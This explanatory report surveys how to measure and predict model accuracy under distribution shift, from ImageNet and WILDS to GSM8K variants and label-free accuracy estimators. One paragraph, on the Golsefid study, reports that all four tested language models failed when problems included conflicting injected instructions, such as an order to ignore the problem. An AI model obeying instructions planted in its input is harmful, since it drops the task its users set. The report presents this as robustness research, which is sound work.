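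Newer models lose less accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, but they still have trouble with larger changes. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) rewrote the story and facts of each problem but kept its numbers and answer, so a spreading plague might become a spreading rumour. The table shows some of their results as percentage-point drops from accuracy on the original GSM8K.

| Model | New names and numbers | Rewritten facts as well |
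|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| o3 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 5.2 | 11.8 |
| Average of 14 models and settings | 2.4 | 8.3 |

The second column probably overstates the effect of unfamiliar wording. To remove easy versions, Singh and colleagues discarded many that three older models handled alike. With the strictest filter, the average fall across their rewritten sets reached about 28% of the original accuracy. Some rewrites also added a step, such as by giving the change from $1,100 as 1% instead of $11. GPT-5.1 is the newest model in these studies and is already some way behind models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the falls may well be different for current models.

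*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) is the closest match to Lohn's experiment. It tests four models on the same 100 problems, using seven kinds of alteration at five levels. For most alterations, the level depends on how much of the text actually changed, not on how much change the tester requested. Golsefid defines a collapse point as the first level at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's score on the unaltered problems.

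The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never collapsed under paraphrasing, spelling mistakes, formatting changes, irrelevant sentences or padding. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences, and the small model Phi-4-mini collapsed at the second level of spelling mistakes. All four collapsed when the text included instructions that conflicted with the task, such as an order to ignore the problem.

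Averaged over all seven kinds of alteration, accuracy held up fairly well until level 4 and then fell sharply. For o4-mini, it went from 98% on the unaltered problems to 65% at level 5. Most of that drop comes from the seventh kind, which makes a problem unanswerable. Its five "levels" are five different reasons the problem can't be answered, rather than increasing degrees of severity. Level 5 is an impossible premise, which three of the models recognised only 7–8% of the time. A certifier who saw only the averaged curve would look for a severity threshold that doesn't exist.

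### From artificial changes to natural ones

When the alteration changes only one thing, a tester can plot performance against the size of that change and know what caused any decline, which few other methods allow. Testers still need to show that artificial fog affects a model as real fog does.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested how well one predicts the other in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, some artificial and some natural, such as new photographs from other sources. Classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary pictures tend to be more accurate on altered ones too, so a raw comparison would mostly show which classifiers were better overall. They therefore measured effective robustness,

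ρ(f) = a_Q(f) − β(a_P(f)),

where a_P and a_Q are the accuracies on ordinary and shifted pictures, and β gives the accuracy on shifted pictures that is typical for classifiers with the same a_P. If classifiers that score 75% on ordinary pictures usually score 63% on the new photographs, one that scores 66% has an effective robustness of three points.

Classifiers with high effective robustness to artificial changes often had little or none to natural ones. Most of the techniques researchers had proposed for improving robustness didn't help with the natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, and even that left most of the gap.

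Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 1,000 photographs with real blur and found that methods which helped with simulated blur also helped with these, but not with some other natural shifts, such as a change of country. The two studies can be reconciled because real blur damages a picture in much the same way as simulated blur, whereas a photograph from another country is sharp but shows different things.

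Some of the progress on artificial tests was also narrower than it seemed. Li, Klein and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie that some alterations to training pictures raised ImageNet-C scores because they resembled the test's own alterations.

Even when an artificial change is the right kind, it may be the wrong size. Deep Speech 2 got 42.55% of words wrong in simulated noise and 21.59% in real noise, and people also found the simulated recordings much harder. A tester who used the simulation to predict the real error rate would have overestimated it by a factor of about two. Overestimating is the safer mistake, but another simulation could underestimate the error rate.

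An airline could check its fog simulator by recording real approaches at a few measured visibilities and comparing the network's error rates on those recordings with its error rates in artificial fog at the same visibilities. If the error rates agree, the curve measured in artificial fog is a reasonable guide to the visibilities in between. It is a less certain guide to fog thicker than any in the recordings, and it doesn't cover changes that nobody thought to simulate.

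## Tests on data collected in new places or newly written

Testers can cover changes that nobody thought to simulate by collecting real data from another hospital, camera, country or year. They pay people to label the data, then compare the model's accuracy on it with its accuracy on a held-out test set. Alternatively, they can build a new version of a well-known test set by repeating the procedure that produced the original. Both methods estimate the drop in accuracy directly, without theoretical assumptions, but they require new labels and give testers less control over what changes. Two hospitals differ in many ways, so a tester may learn how far accuracy fell without learning why.

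### Rebuilding a famous test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a new test set with no distribution shift. They collected pictures from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied ImageNet's pictures, and paid online workers to select those that matched each label, using the original instructions. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures, so its sampling error is about one percentage point either way. Classifiers still scored roughly 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original test set, and the most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10 with 2,000 pictures, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points.

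Each extra point of accuracy on the original ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that scores dropped because the models were tailored to the old pictures. Researchers had compared models on those pictures for almost ten years and kept the designs that scored best. If this had tailored the models to them, recent models should have improved less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tailoring could still have caused a drop of about the same size in every model's score.

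They think a small difference in how people selected the pictures is more likely. They recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the category in question, and built three test sets from the same pool:

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
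| At least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest frequencies in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets have correct labels and come from the same website, yet the measured change varies by 14 points. A tester who kept only the clearest pictures would have reported that the models did better on new data. An airline could easily make this mistake by collecting pictures at a new airport and throwing out those its labellers found difficult.

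### Photographs taken to order

People share photographs that they like, so ImageNet mostly shows objects in their usual places and from their usual side. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid almost 6,000 people to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and a rotation for the object. The team checked 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000, in 313 categories. On the 113 categories shared with ImageNet, six ImageNet classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet.

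The random instructions also helped to explain the fall in accuracy. The gap between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. When Barbu and colleagues counted only the favourable conditions, accuracy returned to most of its usual level.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, found another cause of the lower accuracy on ObjectNet. ImageNet pictures often contain a single object, while ObjectNet pictures contain several, so a classifier can correctly name one of the objects and still be marked wrong. Borji drew boxes around the intended objects in 18,574 photographs and gave the networks only what was inside. This raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points in Borji's own runs, to 10 to 15 points above the figures that Barbu and colleagues had reported, but a large gap to ImageNet remained. For bananas, cropping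 raised accuracy from 27% to 70%.

Clutter should count towards the measured drop in performance if the system will encounter it in use. A kitchen robot will see several objects at once, so the full drop is relevant. ObjectNet's reported drop overstates the problem for a machine that inspects one item at a time on a conveyor belt.

### New hospitals and new cameras

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in several fields to assemble *WILDS*, ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. One, Camelyon17, has about 450,000 small patches from 50 microscope slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to decide whether a patch contains tumour. Koh and colleagues trained networks on 302,436 patches from three hospitals and tested them on 85,054 patches from a fourth, which they chose because its patches looked the most unusual.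 Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3%.

At the remaining hospital, accuracy was 84.9%. That figure is slightly inflated because Koh and colleagues also used this hospital's data to choose the training settings. Even so, a tester with data from only one of the two hospitals would have reported a fall of either 8 or 23 points, depending on the hospital.

The 93.2% is also inflated, because the patches used to measure it come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. The drop therefore reflects both new tissue and a new hospital.

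Part of any such fall may simply reflect harder cases. Write a_P and a_Q for accuracy on the familiar and the new population, f_P for the model under test, and f_Q for a model trained on the new population. Then

a_P(f_P) − a_Q(f_P) = [a_Q(f_Q) − a_Q(f_P)] + [a_P(f_P) − a_Q(f_Q)].

The drop in accuracy on data from a new place combines the loss from training on the wrong population with the difference in difficulty between the two populations. To isolate the first, Koh and colleagues moved one of the unusual hospital's ten slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the loss came from training on the wrong population. Researchers need this breakdown to build better training methods, but a certifier needs the total drop, because a missed tumour does the same harm whatever caused the error.

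The wildlife example, iWildCam, has 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic cameras, and the task is to name the species. About a third of the photographs show no animal. Koh and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 243 of the cameras and reported accuracy, the share of photographs the network got right, and macro F1. Macro F1 scores each species separately from 0 to 100 and averages the scores, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

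| Test photographs | Number | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cameras, first set of new days | 7,314 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| Familiar cameras, second set of new days | 8,154 | 75.7 | 47.0 |
| 32 new cameras | 14,961 | 62.7 | 37.4 |
| 48 new cameras | 42,791 | 71.6 | 31.0 |

Koh and colleagues compare the second and fourth rows. Macro F1 fell by 16 points but accuracy by only 4, which is less than the difference in accuracy between the two sets from familiar cameras. Which of the two groups of new cameras scores higher depends on the measure, partly because they have different species and different shares of empty photographs. A conservationist looking for endangered animals would find the fall severe, while someone who only wanted to discard empty frames might hardly notice it.

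A high average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy on parts of the data. In another WILDS collection, a model that detects abusive online comments was right 92.2% of the time overall. But when Koh and colleagues measured accuracy separately for abusive and harmless comments that mentioned each of eight demographic groups, the lowest result was 56.0%. These comments came from the same kinds of articles as the training data, so a tester could have found the problem without collecting data from new sources.

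Koh and colleagues selected the datasets in WILDS for their large drops in performance. They also tried datasets where the shift reduced performance little, including one on recognising objects from cars in new locations and one on judging product reviews from later years. WILDS is therefore not a fair sample of deployments, and its average drop would be a poor forecast for a new application.

### Newly written questions for language models

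In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made a new version of GSM8K, the arithmetic test from the previous section, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model, and matched them to the originals in the number of steps and the size of the answers. Other people who tried to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

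Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems. Several versions of Phi and Mistral, two families of mostly small models, did consistently worse, while the scores of the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all.

The likely cause is contamination, meaning that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, although this accounted for only about a third of the variation. Two models that predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

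Contamination inflates the baseline. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the old questions and gets a share a of all other questions right. Its old score is m + (1 − m)a, its new score is a, and the apparent fall is

m(1 − a).

If a model has memorised 20% of the old questions and its true accuracy is 70%, it scores 76% on the old test and 70% on the new one. The 6-point fall occurs because memorisation inflated the old score. None of it is degradation under a shift, since the new questions are of exactly the same kind.

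The formula also shows why a small gap does not prove that the training data were clean. If the true accuracy is 95%, the same amount of memorisation produces a gap of only one point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models either could solve the problems anyway or had more careful developers. They lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

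GSM1k cannot measure how a model performs far from its training data, and it is hard to see how any outside tester could design a test that can, because developers of leading language models seldom publish that data. By contrast, anyone can check whether the roughly 1.3 million training pictures of an ordinary ImageNet classifier include a chair lying on its side. A tester without the training data can tell that a question's wording is new, but not how unusual the problem is. A question written yesterday may resemble thousands of training examples, and one that seems bizarre may have a close match on some obscure website.

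New questions also stop being new once models can train on them. Zhang and colleagues kept theirs private but promised to publish them by June 2025, so later models may have trained on them. As a precaution, each published ObjectNet photograph has a red border one pixel wide, which makes copies in other collections easier to recognise. Testers remove the border before using the photograph.

More recent work on arithmetic problems has often rewritten old questions, which is cheaper than commissioning new ones. Scores fell by an average of 8.3 points on the 2026 rewrites by Singh and colleagues, but this could be because models had memorised the originals, because the stories were unfamiliar, or because a filter removed easy versions. The GSM1k problems match the originals in style and difficulty, so unfamiliar stories and harder questions are unlikely to explain a gap there, and memorisation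 is the most likely cause. GSM1k's design is therefore better for detecting contamination, although its results are for models that are now old.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that measurements at a new site often also apply to models that nobody has tested there. Their method was to train many different models on the same familiar data, test each on a familiar and a new set of labelled examples, and plot one accuracy against the other. They did this with more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large networks, and for many shifts the points fell close to a straight line.

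The line is straightest after a probit transform, which replaces an accuracy a with z = Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%, which would otherwise bunch together.

The table gives some of the fits. R² is the share of the variation in the new accuracies that the line accounts for.

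| Familiar data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same pictures in artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

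Two of the models that Recht and colleagues tested are enough to show how to read a prediction off such a line. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 56.5% on ImageNet and 44.0% on ImageNetV2, which become 0.16 and −0.15. PNASNet, from 2018, scored 82.9% and 72.2%, which become 0.95 and 0.59. The line through these two points is

z_new = 0.94 z_old − 0.305.

A third network, ResNet-152, scored 78.3% on ImageNet, so its z_old is 0.78. The line gives a z_new of 0.43, or an accuracy of 66.7%, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. For a version of VGG-19, the line gives 62.0% and the measured accuracy was 61.9%.

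Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and a classifier with skill s gets the picture right with probability Φ(s − τ). Its accuracy on the whole set is then Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), and the probit transform turns this into

z = (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1).

z is a linear function of s on any test set, so its values on two test sets are linearly related. The important assumption is that a single number describes each classifier's skill, so the same pictures are hard for all classifiers.

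Fitting the line takes labelled data from the new site, so anyone who can fit it can also test the model in question directly. The line is therefore most helpful for later models. If an airline has already tested 30 networks at a new airport, it can use an updated network's ordinary test score to predict how that network will do there. The tester also needs many models, because any two points fit a line and only more points can show whether the pattern is real. A related method, agreement on the line, replaces the labels with a count of how often models agree.

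Extrapolation is the most doubtful step for safety-critical systems. If the line above continued that far, a network with 99.99% accuracy on ImageNet would have about 99.93% on ImageNetV2, or about seven times as many errors. But the most accurate network used to fit the line scored 82.9% on ImageNet, and the pattern may not hold at such low error rates.

### Shifts that break the line

On Camelyon17, accuracy at the familiar hospitals does not reliably predict accuracy at the new one. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% at the new one. Some of this variation is unrelated to the network's design. When Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times with different random starting points, its accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If a manufacturer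 retrains a network after certification, even with the same data and settings, the earlier result at a new hospital may no longer apply.

Gaussian noise, a random speckle often added to test pictures, also gives a poor linear fit on CIFAR-10, with an R² of 0.44. To explain this, Miller and colleagues showed in a simplified mathematical setting that a line appears if the shift preserves the pattern of variation across pixels, apart from its overall size. When they used noise with the same pattern of variation as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93.

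Pretraining, in which a model first learns from another large dataset, can move a model to a different line. On the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, but on the satellite images both groups followed the same line. An airline that switched to a pretrained network could not assume that its old line still applied.

In the worst cases the line slopes downwards, so the models with the best ordinary test scores do worst at the new site. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the answer, can be enough to cause this. Spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere, can have the same effect.

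As an invented example, suppose a network can recognise runways either by their shape or by their approach lights. Using the shape gives the right answer 80% of the time everywhere. Using the lights gives the right answer for 95% of the training pictures, but 90% of the time in country A and 50% of the time in country B.

| Share of pictures the network judges by the lights | Familiar accuracy | Country A | Country B |
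|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 87.5% | 85% | 65% |
| All | 95% | 90% | 50% |

The line rises on data from country A, so a tester would conclude that the network with the best ordinary score is the safest choice abroad. In country B, that network does no better than chance. The line rises wherever the lights are still a better guide than the shape, so a neat line may only mean that the tester chose a shift that left the spurious correlation mostly intact.

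According to *Spawrious* (2023), several common benchmarks do not reverse the spurious correlations in their training data, which is a serious criticism of the benchmarks on which researchers found the line. In the satellite collection, for example, the test images are just several years newer than the training images. Reversing a correlation can make models fail badly. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers added a very strong spurious correlation to medical data. Models with standard training relied on it completely and did worse than guessing when the researchers reversed it.

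A planted correlation may be stronger than any in a real hospital, and testing with one does not show how often deployment reverses a correlation. The falls measured in WILDS and ImageNetV2 remain valid, but the criticism means that a tester should look for plausible shortcuts, such as approach lights, and collect pictures in which relying on them gives the wrong answer.

Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Curation Matters* that concept shift is much more common in tables, such as medical or financial records, than in pictures, because tables often leave out something that affects the answer. Two people with the same recorded age, job and education may earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico, and even a better model cannot account for the difference if the table omits the local cost of living.

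Mattioli and colleagues also found that a line can appear for a trivial reason. They trained models to predict whether working adults in six parts of the United States earned more than $50,000 a year, after a language model had turned each row of the table into a list of numbers. Many of the models collapsed, meaning they gave everyone the same answer. If 60% of people in one state and 80% in another earn less than the threshold, every model that always answers "less" scores 60% in the first state and 80% in the second. A cluster of such models at one point, with working models elsewhere, can produce a high R² that doesn't indicate how well a working model will perform after the shift. Testers can catch this by checking how often each model gives each answer.

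### From the tested sites to the next one

Testing a model on labeled data from a new site measures how far its performance actually falls there, including the effects of everything that changed. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten methods that predict performance without labels and found that they generally fail on natural shifts. But a manufacturer usually wants to sell to hospitals where nobody has tested the model, and the sample size for predicting performance there is the number of hospitals tested, however many image patches each one supplied.

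In Camelyon17, accuracy was 84.9% and 70.3% on data from two hospitals not seen in training. The usual formula for a 95% prediction interval, applied to these two results, gives a range for a third hospital of about 160 percentage points either side of their average. That range covers every possible accuracy, so the two results don't narrow down the accuracy to expect at a third hospital.

A simpler rule avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution. If the tested sites and the next one are all random draws from the same population of sites, the next is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it turns out worse than all n tested sites is therefore at most

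1/(n + 1).

This is one in three for two hospitals and about 2% for the 48 new wildlife cameras. The assumption is reasonable for the cameras because Koh and colleagues divided them at random, but it would no longer be reasonable if ecologists began placing cameras on another continent.

With 19 randomly chosen test sites, the chance that the next site scores below all of them falls to 5%. An airline could draw 19 airports at random from all those it might serve, measure the network's accuracy at each, and treat the lowest result as a fairly safe lower bound for the next airport. If it picked the 19 busiest airports instead, the lowest result would be a poor guide to accuracy at a small mountain airport.

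## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

An airline can often get thousands of pictures from a new airport before anyone has labelled them with the right answers. A hospital considering a model has plenty of its own scans, but checking the diagnoses takes months. In both cases the tester has the model, some labelled validation data (held-out examples from the familiar population) and unlabelled inputs from the intended site. Several methods use only these to predict the model's accuracy at the site. Unlabelled inputs can't determine accuracy without an assumption about how the site's data differs from the familiar population, so each method relies on one, often unstated.

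### Two methods that use confidence

A classifier gives every possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the largest of these probabilities. If confidence always matched the share of right answers, the average confidence at the new site would equal the accuracy there. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so their average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed using only the change in average confidence. Their method, the difference of confidences, is

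predicted accuracy = validation accuracy − (average confidence on validation data − average confidence on new data).

Suppose a runway network is right on 90% of the validation pictures with an average confidence of 95%, and its average confidence at the new airport is 83%. The method predicts an accuracy of 90 − 12 = 78% at the new airport. This assumes that the network is overconfident by five points both there and on the validation pictures. If it is overconfident by 15 points at the new airport, its true accuracy there is 68%.

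Guillory and colleagues also fitted a regression on artificially damaged pictures to predict the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. On natural shifts, the regression cut the prediction error by nearly half compared with the other methods they tried. Those included statistical distances between the old and new pictures, such as the Fréchet distance. The distances worked on new kinds of artificial damage but did worse than plain average confidence on natural shifts.

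Average thresholded confidence, from Garg and colleagues, predicts accuracy from the share of answers above a confidence threshold, rather than from average confidence. If the network is right on 90% of the validation pictures, the tester sets a threshold that 90% of the validation confidences exceed. If 75% of the confidences on the new pictures exceed the same threshold, the predicted accuracy is 75%.

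The threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Some answers above it are wrong and some below it are right, and the estimate is correct when the two groups are the same size:

predicted accuracy − true accuracy = (share confident but wrong) − (share unsure but right).

On the validation data, the share of predictions that are confident but wrong equals the share that are unsure but right, because the tester chose the threshold to make them equal. If each share is 5% on the new pictures, the accuracy estimate of 75% is exact. If 15% are confident but wrong and 2% are unsure but right, the true accuracy is 62%.

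The method is also poorly suited to very reliable models. If a network is right on 9,999 of 10,000 validation pictures, the threshold must be just above the network's lowest confidence on any of them, so one picture largely determines the estimate.

### Agreement on the line and optimal transport

The method in the previous section requires labels from the new site to fit the line that relates accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data. Baek and colleagues reported in 2022 that when such a line exists, the rates at which pairs of networks agree on the two kinds of data fall on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a tester with several networks can fit the line to agreement rates and then use it to estimate accuracy on the new data.

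For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84% of the familiar pictures and 69% of the new ones, and another pair agrees on 97.7% and 93.3%. The probit transform turns these into 1 and 0.5, and 2 and 1.5, so the line is z_new = z_old − 0.5. If a network is 90% accurate on the familiar pictures, its z_old is 1.28. Its z_new is then 0.78, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 78% on the new pictures. The method assumes that accuracy follows a line. It can also go wrong if the networks rely on the same shortcut, since they will then agree on the same wrong answers.

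Confidence optimal transport, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2023, assumes that each label is as common at the new site as in the validation data. It assigns labels to the new pictures in those proportions so that the average probability the network gave to the assigned labels is as high as possible. The predicted error is 1 minus that average.

Suppose half the validation pictures show a runway. At the new site, the network answers "runway" for 70 of 100 pictures and "no runway" for 30, always with 90% confidence. Average confidence would predict an error of 10%. To restore the expected 50–50 mix, the method relabels 20 of the "runway" pictures. Each of these adds 0.9 to the predicted number of errors, and each of the other 80 adds 0.1, so the predicted error is (18 + 8)/100 = 26%. The extra 16 points are justified only if runways are as common at the new site as in the validation pictures.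 A thresholded version of the method treats these per-picture values the way Garg and colleagues treat confidences.

### How far off the estimates are

Garg and colleagues adjusted each network's confidences to match its accuracy on the validation data, then measured the average gap between estimated and true accuracy. The table gives some of the results in percentage points. The third column shows a simpler method related to agreement on the line. This method trains the same network twice from different random starting points and uses the rate at which the two versions disagree as the estimated error rate.

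| Shift | Difference of confidences | Disagreement of two networks | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to natural variants | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet to artificial damage | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images from later years | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews by new reviewers | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Abusive online comments | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
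| Living things, new kinds | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.3 | 29.6 | 20.1 |

In the tests with new kinds, the pictures show kinds of thing that were missing from training but belong to categories the network learned. For example, a network might learn "dog" from terriers and then be tested on poodles. This situation is common in deployment, and in these tests the best of the three methods misestimated accuracy by 14 to 20 points.

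Fitting a regression to the difference of confidences reduces its error but doesn't solve the problem. In a separate comparison on living things, Garg and colleagues fitted the regression using labelled pictures of familiar kinds under other shifts. This reduced the error on new kinds from 24.4 to 13.3 points, still more than the 10.2 points for average thresholded confidence without a regression.

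### The ODP-Bench comparison

ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues' benchmark, tests ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. Earlier studies mostly used variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ODP-Bench adds data from new hospitals and cameras, changes of artistic style and background, and three datasets whose test pictures come only from the group that models handle worst.

For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted and by true accuracy and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

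ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The table shows the four methods explained above.

| Dataset | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence | Agreement on the line | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage | 0.884 | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.980 |
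| ImageNet-V2 | 0.958 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.357 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.742 | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.844 |
| iWildCam (new wildlife cameras) | 0.341 | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.190 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | −0.506 | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.796 |
| Waterbirds (waterbirds on land) | 0.825 | 0.219 | 0.473 | −0.960 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.162 | −0.922 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | −0.752 | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.786 |

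Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if its correlation is above 0.7. Nine of the ten methods were effective on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but none was effective on CelebA, iWildCam or another wildlife collection. They conclude that current methods work on artificial corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

The results varied widely by dataset and by method. Nine methods were effective on NICO++, whose shifts are natural, but only two were effective on a corrupted version of a smaller ImageNet. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easy because new backgrounds mostly cause covariate shift. Agreement on the line was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, average thresholded confidence on 19, thresholded optimal transport on 18, and the difference of confidences on only five.

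A tester can't easily tell in advance which method will work. On CheXpert, six methods had negative correlations and only one was effective. That method, which measures how far apart the network's features place the different answers, had a correlation of 0.782 on CheXpert but −0.850 on the online comments. Another method had a negative correlation on 23 of the 29 datasets, but reversing its scores would not have helped on CheXpert, where its correlation was positive.

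### Confident errors from spurious correlations

Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on the worst-group datasets to spurious correlations. In the CelebA training data, most blond people are women and most men have dark hair, so a network can learn to classify hair colour partly by sex. The more it relies on this shortcut, the more often and more confidently it classifies blond men as not blond. A method that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy may then rank the worst networks highest.

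To test this explanation, they predicted accuracy separately for each category in PACS, a dataset of pictures in seven categories and four styles. This also restricts the test to one group at a time, but without a strong spurious correlation. The five methods had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 in every category, so testing on a single group is not enough to make them fail. The evidence would be stronger if they had kept the dataset the same and varied only the strength of the spurious correlation.

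Optimal transport was not among those five methods, and its failure has a simpler explanation. In each worst-group test set, every example has the same correct label, but the method assumes the same mix of labels as in the validation data. In the runway example, suppose all 100 new pictures show a runway. A perfect network answers "runway" every time, and the method has to relabel half of those pictures, so it predicts an error of 50%. A network that misses half the runways produces exactly the assumed mix, and the method predicts an error of 10%. The method therefore predicts a higher error for the better network, which would explain correlations as low as −0.96. Yu and colleagues likewise suggest that the method fails because it assumes the mix of labels changes little.

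Average thresholded confidence can still estimate accuracy correctly when a spurious correlation weakens. Garg and colleagues proved this for a simple classifier that uses one reliable feature and one shortcut. In their example, among cases where the shortcut points the wrong way, the classifier gives as many unsure right answers as confident wrong ones. If such cases become more common, both groups grow equally, so their effects on the estimate still cancel. The result depends on the reliable feature staying as strong as before. If it is weaker at the new site, the method can overestimate accuracy.

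These worst-group tests are harsher than most deployments, since no hospital receives X-rays only from ill women. At an ordinary hospital, errors on that group would affect the overall estimate less, because the data would also include patients for whom the estimate works. But the estimate would be least reliable for the patients on whom the model performs worst, and hospitals most need to know about missed illness.

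### A correct ranking can come with the wrong accuracy

A manufacturer with many candidate models could use a good ranking to choose one, but a certifier usually has one model and needs to know its accuracy. If three models have true accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and a method predicts 60%, 50% and 40%, its rank correlation is a perfect 1 although every estimate is 30 percentage points too low. A method can also estimate each model's accuracy to within a percentage point and still rank the models in the wrong order if their accuracies are nearly the same.

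The published results show the same mismatch between rank correlation and average error. Average thresholded confidence had a rank correlation of 0.983 on RxRx1, a collection of cell images from different laboratory batches, and 0.749 on the product reviews. But in a separate study by Garg and colleagues, its average error was larger on the cell images (4.6 points) than on the reviews (1.6 points). The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough.

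The overall correlation can be misleading even for choosing a model. On one pair of NICO++ backgrounds, average thresholded confidence had a correlation of 0.952 across all the models but only 0.455 among those it ranked highest, which a manufacturer would be choosing between.

An airline might also want to rank airports for a single network, to decide where to test first. ODP-Bench ranks models on the same data, so its results don't show how well the methods would rank airports.

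### A foundation model as a second opinion

All the methods so far rely on the outputs of the model under test or of similar models, and a confident error gives them little to work with. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add a foundation model, a general-purpose model trained on very broad data. They mainly use CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions across the web. Their method, FRAP, works as follows:

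1. Both models give probabilities for each new picture. CLIP's raw probabilities are almost equal for every answer, so FRAP rescales them to resemble those of the model under test as closely as possible.
2. FRAP averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. It scores each picture by how well the tested model's probabilities match this average.
4. It sets a threshold on the validation scores, as in average thresholded confidence, and counts how many new pictures fall below it.

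Suppose the tested network gives "runway" a probability of 90% for each of two pictures. If CLIP gives "runway" 70% for the first picture, that picture's score is 0.75. If CLIP gives "no runway" 70% for the second, the second picture's score is 0.61. A threshold between the two scores would count the second picture as an error, although the network is equally confident about both.

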